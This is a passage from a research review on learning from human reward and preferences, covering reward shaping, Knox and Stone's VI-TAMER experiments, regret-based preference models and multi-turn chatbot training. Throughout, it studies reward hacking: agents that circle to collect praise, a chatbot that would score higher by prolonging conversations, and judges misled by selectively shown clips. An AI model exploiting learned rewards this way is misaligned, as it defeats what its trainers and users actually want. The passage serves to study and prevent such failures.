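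The PPL experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with examples from policies that succeeded 20 or 50 percent of the time. When each example appeared in only one comparison, PPL beat a similar method without policy labels on all six tasks. It succeeded at picking an object out of a bin 84 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the method without labels. A third method, which learned a reward function and planned over it, did slightly better than PPL on two tasks and clearly better on one. A trained program supplied all the judgments, so the experiments show the value of knowing which policy produced the behaviour, but not how people's standards change.

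The judge's beliefs about the agent matter too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between clips of a self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

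The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, which left 46 participants in each group, and analysed only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the people who had seen no video.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge an action by what the agent will be able to do after training. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a driver who sometimes swerves. In the dog study, people instead compared an action with the dog's past behaviour. A COACH trainer can revise their feedback as the learner improves, but someone who labels a fixed set of clips has to anticipate what the learner will be able to do after training.

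A simulation partly supported the argument. The agent had to walk past cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. A simulated judge assumed a rate for these moves, which could be right or wrong.

| Agent's rate of random moves | Average return if the judge assumes no random moves | Average return if the judge assumes the correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
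| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped with the clumsier agents, but with an agent that made only a few random moves, the optimistic judge got better results.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them how it currently behaves. They add that the examples must be representative, because the same technique could be used to manipulate people. A developer who showed only the car's best drives could make people more willing to approve risky driving without making the car any safer.

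## When does planning over human reward send an agent in circles?

A far-sighted agent can sometimes earn more by repeating a loop of praised steps than by finishing its task, as the dog on the three tiles does when γ is above about 0.82. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when programmers began adding extra rewards to speed up learning. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

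Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row. Every move earns −1, except the last one into the goal, which earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every other forward move. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total by going forward and back once more before entering the goal, so it never enters.

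### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agent still earns an extra 3 for each forward move, but now loses an extra 3 for each backward move. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the extra rewards.

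To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards along any path of n steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the path ends at a goal with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the path goes on forever and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0, which again leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it cannot change which behaviour is best.

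Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task in advance.

The three-tile dog shows a limit on what the theorem offers a person who trains by praise. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, so the tiles have potentials of −3, −2 and −1 and the house has 0. At γ = 0.9, the three forward steps earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the two backward steps earn −0.7 and −0.8. At S3, entering the house is worth 1. Stepping back and forward again is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19 per lap, so circling forever is worth 0.19/(1 − 0.81), which is also 1. The feedback therefore gives a planning dog no reason to prefer either. A bone in the house would give it a reason to enter. But if praise is the only reward, praise that follows this formula can't teach a planning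 dog anything, although a greedy dog would walk straight in.

Feedback can suit both greedy and planning agents if it also includes the task reward. Klassen notes that an especially helpful potential is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. The task reward plus the extra reward is then R + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is on average the advantage of an action compared with the best policy. The best action gets 0 and every worse action gets less. A greedy agent therefore takes the best action, and so does a planning agent, because no loop can earn more than 0. However, a trainer who gave this feedback would never praise the agent.

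### Do trainers praise more than they punish?

Real trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8 percent of people's reward signals were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agents generally performed worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative ones. Knox and Stone found a similar pattern in their own records of 27 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught them Mountain Car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts.

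Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game, and many of these agents averaged less than one line. Good performance therefore doesn't explain the excess of praise. The trainers may have thought that encouragement works better, or felt that the agent was ignoring their criticism.

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes earlier tests with TAMER in which trainers' tendency to praise grew as the robot improved. This is compatible with the finding that trainers give less feedback as a learner gets better, because a competent robot makes few mistakes to punish, so praise can make up a larger share of a smaller total.

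People who tend to praise are more likely to create loops that an agent gains reward by repeating, but people without this tendency can create them too. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, most people created such a loop even though their average feedback was close to zero.

### What half a point per step is worth

A loop does not need to earn much per step to outweigh a task that ends. Suppose an agent gets an average of 0.5 per step in a loop and γ is 0.99. The whole series is worth

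0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

Knox and Stone use this example to show that the problem isn't limited to γ = 1, where any circuit with positive total reward has infinite value. The shortest route to a goal in their grid experiments takes 19 steps. We can compare the loop with a route of that length on which the trainer gives a full point for every step.

| γ | Loop at 0.5 per step, forever | 19-step route at 1 per step |
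|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 19 |

At γ = 0.99, the trainer could make the route worth 50 by giving a bigger reward for the last step, but that reward would have to be about forty times the reward for an ordinary step.

The comparison at γ = 0.9 understates the risk of looping because it only covers the start of the route. The value of finishing falls as the agent gets closer to the goal, since fewer praised steps remain. With six steps left, the rest of the route is worth about 4.7, so the agent would turn back and enter a similar loop if one were available at that point.

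### VI-TAMER

To test how discounting affects training, Knox and Stone needed agents that differed only in how far ahead they planned. If an agent planned poorly, it might fail because it hadn't found the behaviour that would receive the most human reward, and its failure would reveal little about the objective. They therefore built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer with value iteration, a standard planning method.

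VI-TAMER has a complete map of the task, so it knows where each move leads, but it has to learn from the trainer which moves are good. TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback, R̂(s, a), for each action. Meanwhile, the planner keeps going through all the states and updating their values:

new V(s) = the highest, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

The agent picks the action with the highest R̂(s, a) + γV(s′). When γ = 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER becomes ordinary TAMER.

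Planning can produce a loop within two sweeps. In the three-tile dog example, with +1 for forward steps, −0.5 for backward steps and γ = 0.9, all values start at 0 and the planner updates S1, S2 and S3 in that order. After the first sweep, each tile has a value of 1, and the dog at S3 would go in. In the second sweep, the value of S2 rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Stepping back from S3 is now worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21, which is more than the 1 for going in, so the dog turns round.

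In the grid experiments, VI-TAMER did a sweep every 20 milliseconds and moved every 800 milliseconds, so it had about 40 sweeps between moves to adjust its plan. This was usually enough for the plan to catch up with a change in the reward model within a few moves.

### One set of rewards at many discount factors

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone took reward models that TAMER had already learned from 19 trainers in the Mountain Car task, froze them, and used each one to train new agents with discount factors from 0 to 1. The task was too large for VI-TAMER's sweeps, so these agents used a version of Sarsa that looked up to three steps ahead. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps.

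At γ = 1, the agents trained on each of the 19 models ended up failing to reach the goal within 400 steps, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19 models. Many agents did well at first and then got worse as they learned to collect more reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

These agents were succeeding by the measure they had learned to maximise. With each of the 19 reward models, the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Each model stayed the same across discount factors, so differences in the trainers' feedback cannot explain the change.

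The experiment's weakness is that people had given all the feedback to greedy agents. A person who saw an agent circling might have stopped praising it, but these trainers had no chance to do so.

### Forty-two trainers and a thirsty robot

Trainers had that chance in the grid experiment. People recruited online taught "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water in a grid of 30 squares. They first steered the robot to the water themselves and practised training it. They could press the reward or punishment key repeatedly to send a stronger signal. Knox and Stone let trainers choose their own strategy and promised 25 percent more pay to those whose robots did best.

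Each robot used VI-TAMER with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 in each group.

Success fell steadily as γ rose. The greedy group was significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than the group at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but did not differ significantly from the group at γ = 0.7. The groups were too small to detect a modest drop in success at γ = 0.7.

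Knox and Stone then looked for positive circuits in the reward models, counting only loops that returned to the same square. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3 percent. A perfect planner at γ = 1 would never reach the water with any of these 35 models. They included all ten models from the greedy group, yet that group was the most successful, because a greedy agent doesn't add up the rewards around a loop.

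The trainers tried to adapt. Everyone in the greedy group gave more praise than punishment, while most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave more punishment. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than all the others. As γ rose, robots started to fail at lower ratios, so trainers of far-sighted robots had to be stricter to succeed. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote, "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

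Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit, because a small loop can earn net praise even if the total across the whole grid is negative. It is also harder to blame a lack of effort, since these trainers, unlike the teachers in Ho and colleagues' study, stood to lose extra pay if their robots failed.

### Why starting again removes the penalty for finishing

When a planning agent reaches a goal, it loses all the praise it could have earned by staying away. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing, so that the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal, like the dog whose owner carries it back to S1. The trainer sees the same task as before.

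The change matters because it makes the agent's best behaviour independent of how generous the trainer is overall. Suppose a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward. In a continuing task, the value of any behaviour rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Every option gets the same increase, so the best one stays the best. In an episodic task, a behaviour that finishes in k steps gains only

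c + γc + … + γᵏ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

while one that never finishes still gains the full c/(1 − γ). Extra generosity therefore favours whatever takes longest.

We can test this with two owners of the three-tile dog. The strict owner gives 0 for each forward step and −1.5 for each backward step. The generous owner adds 1 to both, giving the familiar +1 and −0.5. The table shows what the dog can expect at S3 with γ = 0.9.

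| Choice at S3 | Strict owner | Generous owner | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic: enter the house | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Episodic: circle forever | −7.9 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Continuing: enter, return to S1 and repeat | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Continuing: circle forever | −7.9 | 2.1 | 10 |

Both owners distinguish forward from backward steps in the same way, but in the episodic task the strict owner's dog goes in and the generous owner's dog circles. In the continuing task, both dogs go in.

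A continuing task still contains positive circuits, and the intended behaviour is now one of them. A far-sighted agent will choose it only if it earns more reward per step in the long run than any other circuit. This is a problem for trainers like the 16 in Ho and colleagues' experiment who rewarded any step along the path, in either direction. If steps in both directions earn equal praise, pacing up and down the path is worth as much as going into the house and starting again, so the dog has no reason to prefer the house.

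Knox and Stone mention continuing to give the agent positive reward after it finishes as another possible solution. They suggest this may be closer to what animals experience, since an animal that completes one activity can seek rewards elsewhere. Sending the agent back to the start when it finishes has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to what it expects from another trip.

### What a planner can learn from praise

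Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this one change and 107 usable trainers, about twenty at each discount factor. Success rates were now similar for every γ below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps. They describe this result as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward. At γ = 1 only 12 of 23 robots succeeded, but that setting doesn't suit a continuing task, because endless praise has infinite value whatever the agent does.

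Trainers also no longer had to be strict. Excluding γ = 1, the trainers of successful robots did not become more punitive as γ rose. At γ = 0.9 and below, robots that received a higher proportion of praise tended to do better, as one would expect if people praise good behaviour.

If greedy and planning robots succeed equally often, designers might as well use the simpler greedy method. Knox and Stone therefore tested whether the successful robots had learned anything beyond the route. They started each robot from ten squares off the best path, some of which it might never have visited, and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. Robots with higher discount factors reached it more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful robots reached it from all ten squares.

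Next, they put an obstacle two squares below the goal, which blocked the best route. They set the predicted reward for the two moves into that square to 0, since the robot could not know what its trainer would think of bumping into the obstacle. The robot again had 100 steps to find the water.

| γ | Successful robots that found a way round |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
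| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Knox and Stone take these results as evidence that far-sighted agents learned about the goal as well as the steps towards it. They suggest that such an agent might eventually find a better policy than its trainer had in mind.

The obstacle test is better evidence for this than the test with different starting squares. A planner that starts off the path can do well by heading for the nearest square where people usually praised it, then following the old route. This is an advantage over a greedy agent, but it doesn't require the planner to have learned that the water is the goal. Knox and Stone also acknowledge that robots with different discount factors may have explored different squares during training. The obstacle blocks the old route to the water, so the robot has to value what lies beyond the gap. Just over half of the γ = 0.99 robots failed this test, which suggests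 that praise for single steps often doesn't provide enough information about the goal.

### Planning only near the agent

VI-TAMER can update every state between moves because the grid has only 30 squares. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate on states it could soon reach. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this restriction with aVI-TAMER, which simulates sequences of 40 moves from its current position. It selects the moves with a search method used in Go programs, which explores promising moves more often but also tries neglected ones.

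Both planners used γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, where 22 people trained robots with VI-TAMER and 19 with aVI-TAMER. The median VI-TAMER robot first reached the water after 70 steps, and the median aVI-TAMER robot after 250. VI-TAMER robots were also much more likely to reach it ten times within the 450 steps allowed (p = 0.0001).

aVI-TAMER made fewer updates per move, a median of 589 compared with VI-TAMER's 4,800, but Knox and Stone doubt that speed was the main problem. Each extra move of full look-ahead multiplies the number of possibilities by four, so even four times as many updates would have let the robot search less than one move deeper.

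They suspect that praise makes the planner overvalue familiar places. All values start at 0, and if feedback is mostly positive, they rise each time the planner updates them. Over a single 40-step plan at γ = 0.99, the planner values a familiar loop earning 0.5 per step at about 16.5, while a distant square it has never examined stays at 0. The robot stays near the familiar squares, so the planner keeps updating those. The trainer also can't praise moves near the water until the robot gets there.

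The argument that a constant makes no difference in a continuing task still holds, but it applies to the true values of different behaviours, and aVI-TAMER has only worked out some of them. A harsh trainer would have the opposite effect, because familiar squares would fall below 0 and unexplored ones would look better.

Designers could start the agent with higher expectations of places it has not visited. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose starting values come from a potential function makes the same updates as one that receives the corresponding extra rewards. High starting values near the goal could therefore draw the agent there without changing which policy is best. But the designer would have to know where the goal is, and in this kind of training, perhaps only the trainer knows. Raising expectations everywhere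 would make the agent explore in ways that go against its trainer's feedback, and the trainer might conclude that it wasn't learning. Knox and Stone think mild optimism, or starting from an estimate of the average reward, might be a workable compromise.

With aVI-TAMER, Knox and Stone found no significant difference in success between the continuing and episodic tasks. Good behaviour may have been more stable in the continuing task. Among the robots that took the shortest route early in training, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing task, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task (p = 0.09).

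The result was clearer in Mountain Car. When Knox and Stone made the task continuing and reran it with the 19 frozen reward models, performance improved at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by an average of 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. Agents did best on average at γ = 0.7, reaching the goal about eight steps sooner than fully greedy agents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Performance still declined as γ rose further and was especially poor above 0.9. Sarsa also updates its values mainly around the states it visits, so restarting agents when they reached the goal reduced the problem but did not solve it.

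### Adding a way to fail

A trainer could try to prevent loops by giving only punishment, so that the agent gets a higher return by finishing sooner. This can work if every ending is a success. But suppose each step earns −1, the goal is 19 steps away and a pit is five steps away. Without discounting, the agent's return is −19 if it walks to the goal and −5 if it falls into the pit, so it heads for the pit.

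Knox and Stone added such a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water. They tested both planners at γ = 0.99, with the task either ending (episodic) or restarting (continuing) when the robot reached the pit or the water. Between 14 and 16 trainers remained in each of the four groups. VI-TAMER in the continuing task did best. It beat VI-TAMER in the episodic task on all three measures: reaching the water ten times, the number of trips completed and the time to the first success. It also did better than aVI-TAMER in the continuing task, but only the difference in time to first success was significant at the 5 percent level.

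In the episodic task, robots with aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, were more likely to reach the water ten times than robots with VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), perhaps because aVI-TAMER was worse at finding positive circuits. Its local planning had failed to maximise an objective that was itself wrong, so this comparison alone does not show that local planning is better. Improving the planner under that objective would make the agent less useful to its trainer.

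Positive rewards cause similar trouble when they come from a program instead of a person. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines agents that learn by imitation, using a program that scores how closely each action resembles an expert's. Suppose an action that matches the expert's earns 1 and any other action earns 0. The agent can put off finishing by alternating between wrong and right actions. It earns 1 on only half of its steps, but it can continue forever. At γ = 0.99, this is worth more than finishing for any agent 68 or fewer steps from the end. The paper calls this "survival bias" and warns that rewards that are always negative introduce a different bias.

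### Advice for designers and later evidence

If a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, Knox and Stone recommend that the agent either learn greedily or treat its task as continuing. They favour greedy learning for practical systems, because complex tasks will probably force an agent to plan locally. For research, they recommend far-sighted learning, since it could let people teach goals without directing every step. They caution that different instructions, keys or reward values might have changed their results.

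Later researchers have mostly taken the problem as established. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) lists positive circuits and credit assignment among the biggest difficulties in learning from human feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) considers whether designers should exclude positive feedback to avoid such circuits, but notes that people use praise and punishment in different ways. Without praise, an agent might get too little information to learn complex tasks, though the survey says this needs more research. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* repeats the warning about circuits but doesn't test different discount factors.

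The best independent support for the episodic result comes from Ho and colleagues, who used different tasks and hundreds of other participants and found that planning learners also stayed outside and collected praise. The success of far-sighted agents in continuing tasks has less support. Knox and Stone got a similar result when they reran the γ = 0.99 condition with new trainers, but they used the same 30-square grid and the same planner.

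Chuang and colleagues' results suggest that restarting may not be enough for other learners. Their task was also continuing, yet people found far-sighted Q-learners much harder to teach than greedy ones. Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken, so these learners may have had the same difficulty as aVI-TAMER. The task also required teachers to reverse their feedback partway through, and a far-sighted learner may be slower to give up a route that once earned praise. Testing VI-TAMER and a Q-learner on the same task, with the same range of discount factors, could separate these explanations.

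## What do preference comparisons teach a model, and should it plan over the result?

Many systems learn from people's comparisons rather than from praise or punishment. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour, or reads two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and trains the agent on the reward model's predictions. Whether the agent should plan over those predictions depends on how people choose.

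### Two explanations of a choice

Researchers call each stretch of behaviour a segment, σ. The learning algorithm looks for a function g that gives every step a number, so that people tend to choose the segment with the higher total:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(Σg over σ₁ − Σg over σ₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal totals make the choice a coin toss, while a difference of 4 makes it about 98 percent certain.

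Most researchers have assumed that g is reward. This is the partial-return model, in which people prefer the segment that collects more reward:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(Σr over σ₁ − Σr over σ₂)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that is closer to the best possible decisions:

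regret(σ) = Σ[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −ΣA*(s, a)

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

A* is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. COACH instead uses an advantage that compares an action with what the learner currently does.

If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle of a segment cancel, which leaves

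regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Suppose each step costs 1, and two segments both start five steps from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. Both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets differ:

away: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

towards: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose the two segments equally often, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the one where the agent approaches the goal about 98 percent of the time.

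The models can also make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the partial return is high, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, so the regret is high too.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards described as dollars. Participants then compared pairs of three-step segments, which yielded 1,812 choices from 50 people after exclusions. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

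The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best move hard to find from most squares, so conditions were not ideal for the model. But their participants had learned the rules and payoffs, and people judging an unfamiliar task may not know them.

### Why greedy use can be correct

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by partial return. The two formulas have the same form, so the algorithm still finds a g that fits the choices. But this g approximates optimal advantage, and the developer mistakes it for reward.

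An agent that acts greedily on optimal advantage behaves perfectly, because the action with the highest A* is by definition the best one. A developer who believes that g is reward will have the agent plan over it instead. Knox and colleagues proved that this does no harm if g is exact. Their theorem applies to any reward function whose highest value in every state is 0:

1. No reward is above 0, so no sequence of actions can have a positive return. Therefore V*(s) ≤ 0.
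2. Every state offers an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action gets a return of exactly 0, so V*(s) ≥ 0.
3. Together these give V*(s) = 0 in every state.
4. The value of an action is then Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a).

The action with the highest immediate reward is therefore also the best action in the long run. The discount factor makes no difference, because it only multiplies 0.

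The shaped reward built from V* in the previous section has the same property but cannot represent praise. Comparisons avoid this problem because a person only has to say which of two segments is better.

Planning over an exact g is safe but wastes computing time finding actions that the agent could have read directly from g. Still, a learner that does plan benefits because the immediate reward contains so much information. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the task's true reward.

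### How errors bring back the loops

Comparisons only give information about differences, so they don't establish where zero is. Adding a constant c to every value of g raises the totals for two n-step segments by nc each, so the predicted choice stays the same, as does a greedy agent's behaviour. But in a task that can end, the constant can mislead a planning agent, just as a generous trainer's praise can.

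In the earlier example of the dog on three tiles, suppose each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. The optimal advantage is 0 for a forward step and −2 for a backward one. Stepping back from S3 and forward again totals −2, so a planning dog goes into the house. If all the learned values are 1.5 too high, a forward step is worth 1.5 and a backward one −0.5. The round trip then earns +1, and the planning dog never goes in. If the values are 1.5 too low, the planning dog takes the quickest way to end the episode, even if that is a pit. A greedy dog walks straight to the house in all three cases.

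Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is one reason developers often make all training episodes the same length. Adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change which policy is best, just as it doesn't in a continuing task.

Real estimation errors also vary from state to state. In their 2023 experiments, Knox and colleagues used simulated judges who followed the regret model, and compared greedy and planning agents in 1,080 runs on 90 tiny grids. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. The researchers predicted which agent would do better from the loop with the highest total of learned values. A planning agent never finishes if that total is positive and always finishes if it is negative. Never finishing is bad when the task should end but can be good when it should go on forever. The prediction held in 73 of the 75 runs, and both agents were nearly optimal in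 the other two.

Planning can still work better than greedy use when g is imperfect. In a task that should never end, an accidental bias towards continuing can protect a planning agent from mistakes that a greedy agent would make. But a developer can't rely on getting that bias by chance, and Knox and colleagues have not worked out what determines whether the best loop will be positive.

Their remedy is to extend segments past the end of an episode with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. Suppose a judge compares two dogs. The first enters the house and then waits for one step, and the second walks from S1 to S3. Neither has made a mistake, so the judge has no preference. If forward steps have a learned value of c, the totals are c for the first and 2c for the second. These are equal only if c = 0, so the comparison now helps locate zero.

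On 30 larger grids, these extra steps moved the highest value in each state significantly closer to 0, though not all the way. Planning agents performed poorly without the steps and much better with them, while greedy agents did well either way. Developers could also subtract the highest value in each state by hand, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people choose by partial return. If a developer is confident that people choose by regret, acting greedily is simpler.

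### One reply at a time

Chatbot training usually treats a whole reply as a single action, so each segment is one step long. A labeller reads a conversation and compares two possible next replies. Later turns don't affect a reply's score, which amounts to setting γ to 0 across turns.

Published recipes still largely work this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, includes preference data from longer conversations, but the two versions of each conversation differ only in the last turn, to avoid cases where one version is better in some turns and worse in others. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes splitting each conversation into separate examples, one for every reply, with the earlier turns as context. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) also call training on one reply at a time typical.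 They add that developers now mostly use automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and coding, while preference models remain useful for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction. These sources don't establish how the largest companies train their latest chatbots.

If labellers choose by partial return, training one reply at a time is a mistake. Rewards should add up over the whole conversation, so a slightly worse reply now may be worth giving if it leads to much better ones later. One-step comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor γ, because the first reward in a segment is never discounted, so a developer who wanted the chatbot to plan would have to guess how much future rewards should count.

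If labellers choose by regret, the same training is sound. A reply's score already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot should simply choose the reply with the highest score. Knox and colleagues point out that the code would be the same under either interpretation.

However, their evidence for regret comes from people who had learned to play a delivery game, whereas a labeller has to guess what an unseen user wants and how the conversation would continue. Suppose a clarifying question would lead to a much better answer in the next turn. A labeller who thought ahead would prefer the question, but one who wanted a finished answer would prefer a confident guess. Greedy training would then pass the second labeller's short-sightedness on to the model.

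Adding up the scores over several turns would not be a safe correction. Suppose an ideal reply has an advantage of 0 and one that needlessly delays the solution has an advantage of −0.5. Solving the problem at once totals 0, while solving it in the third reply, after two delaying replies, totals −1. If the reward model's scores are all 0.6 too high, the totals become 0.6 and 0.8, so the chatbot scores higher by dragging out the conversation.

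Developers could instead ask people to compare whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025) describes how a reward model for conversations that combine text and images can learn either from choices between replies or from choices between complete conversations with the same opening question. With complete conversations, it matters less whether preferences are modeled by partial return or by regret. Knox and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two models predict the same preferences if both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. But users are unpredictable, so a bad reply could still lead to a good conversation by luck.

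### What turn-by-turn training can cost

Chatbots often do worse when users reveal what they need bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models tend to attempt a full answer too early and then rely too much on that faulty attempt. They did better when they first asked for clarification or discussed the problem in general terms. According to *SeDT* (2026), the study found that aptitude, or how well models do on their good attempts, fell by 16 percent, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad attempts, rose by 112 percent.

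Short-sighted training is one possible cause, and a lack of practice with long conversations is another. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies at the end of a conversation with their replies to the same request on its own. A win rate below 50 percent means the conversation made the replies worse. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 47.6 percent and the small open model Qwen 3 8B scored 53.2 percent.

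Graf and colleagues then added 20,000 artificial conversations to the preference training of a small Olmo 3 model, which raised its win rate from 35.0 to 44.2 percent. This training still used preferences between replies and did not reward the model for what happened afterwards, so training at γ = 0 can close some of the gap. But every request in the test was complete in itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model will ask for missing information.

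*CollabLLM* tests looking ahead more directly. In this 2025 work, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply m by the whole conversation it is expected to lead to, given the history h and the user's goal:

score(m) = E[R*(h, m and the turns that follow, given the goal)]

R* combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another language model's rating of the interaction. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns of the conversation so that the average R* can be estimated. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

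Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the original model, and with the original model under instructions to ask questions:

| Test with simulated users | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: code that passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
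| Documents: interactivity rating out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues also used the document task to test the effect of the horizon. They trained versions that applied the same measures only to the immediate reply, and versions that looked one, two or three turns ahead. Looking ahead produced better documents and more efficient, interactive conversations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the computation required.

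One of their examples shows why. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words but leaves out some details. One reply guesses the details wrong, while another asks about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the guess because it looks more complete. A measure of immediate success gives both replies zero, since neither contains a correct solution. The question scores much higher only when the measure includes the next two or three turns.

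In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. The participants didn't try a version trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

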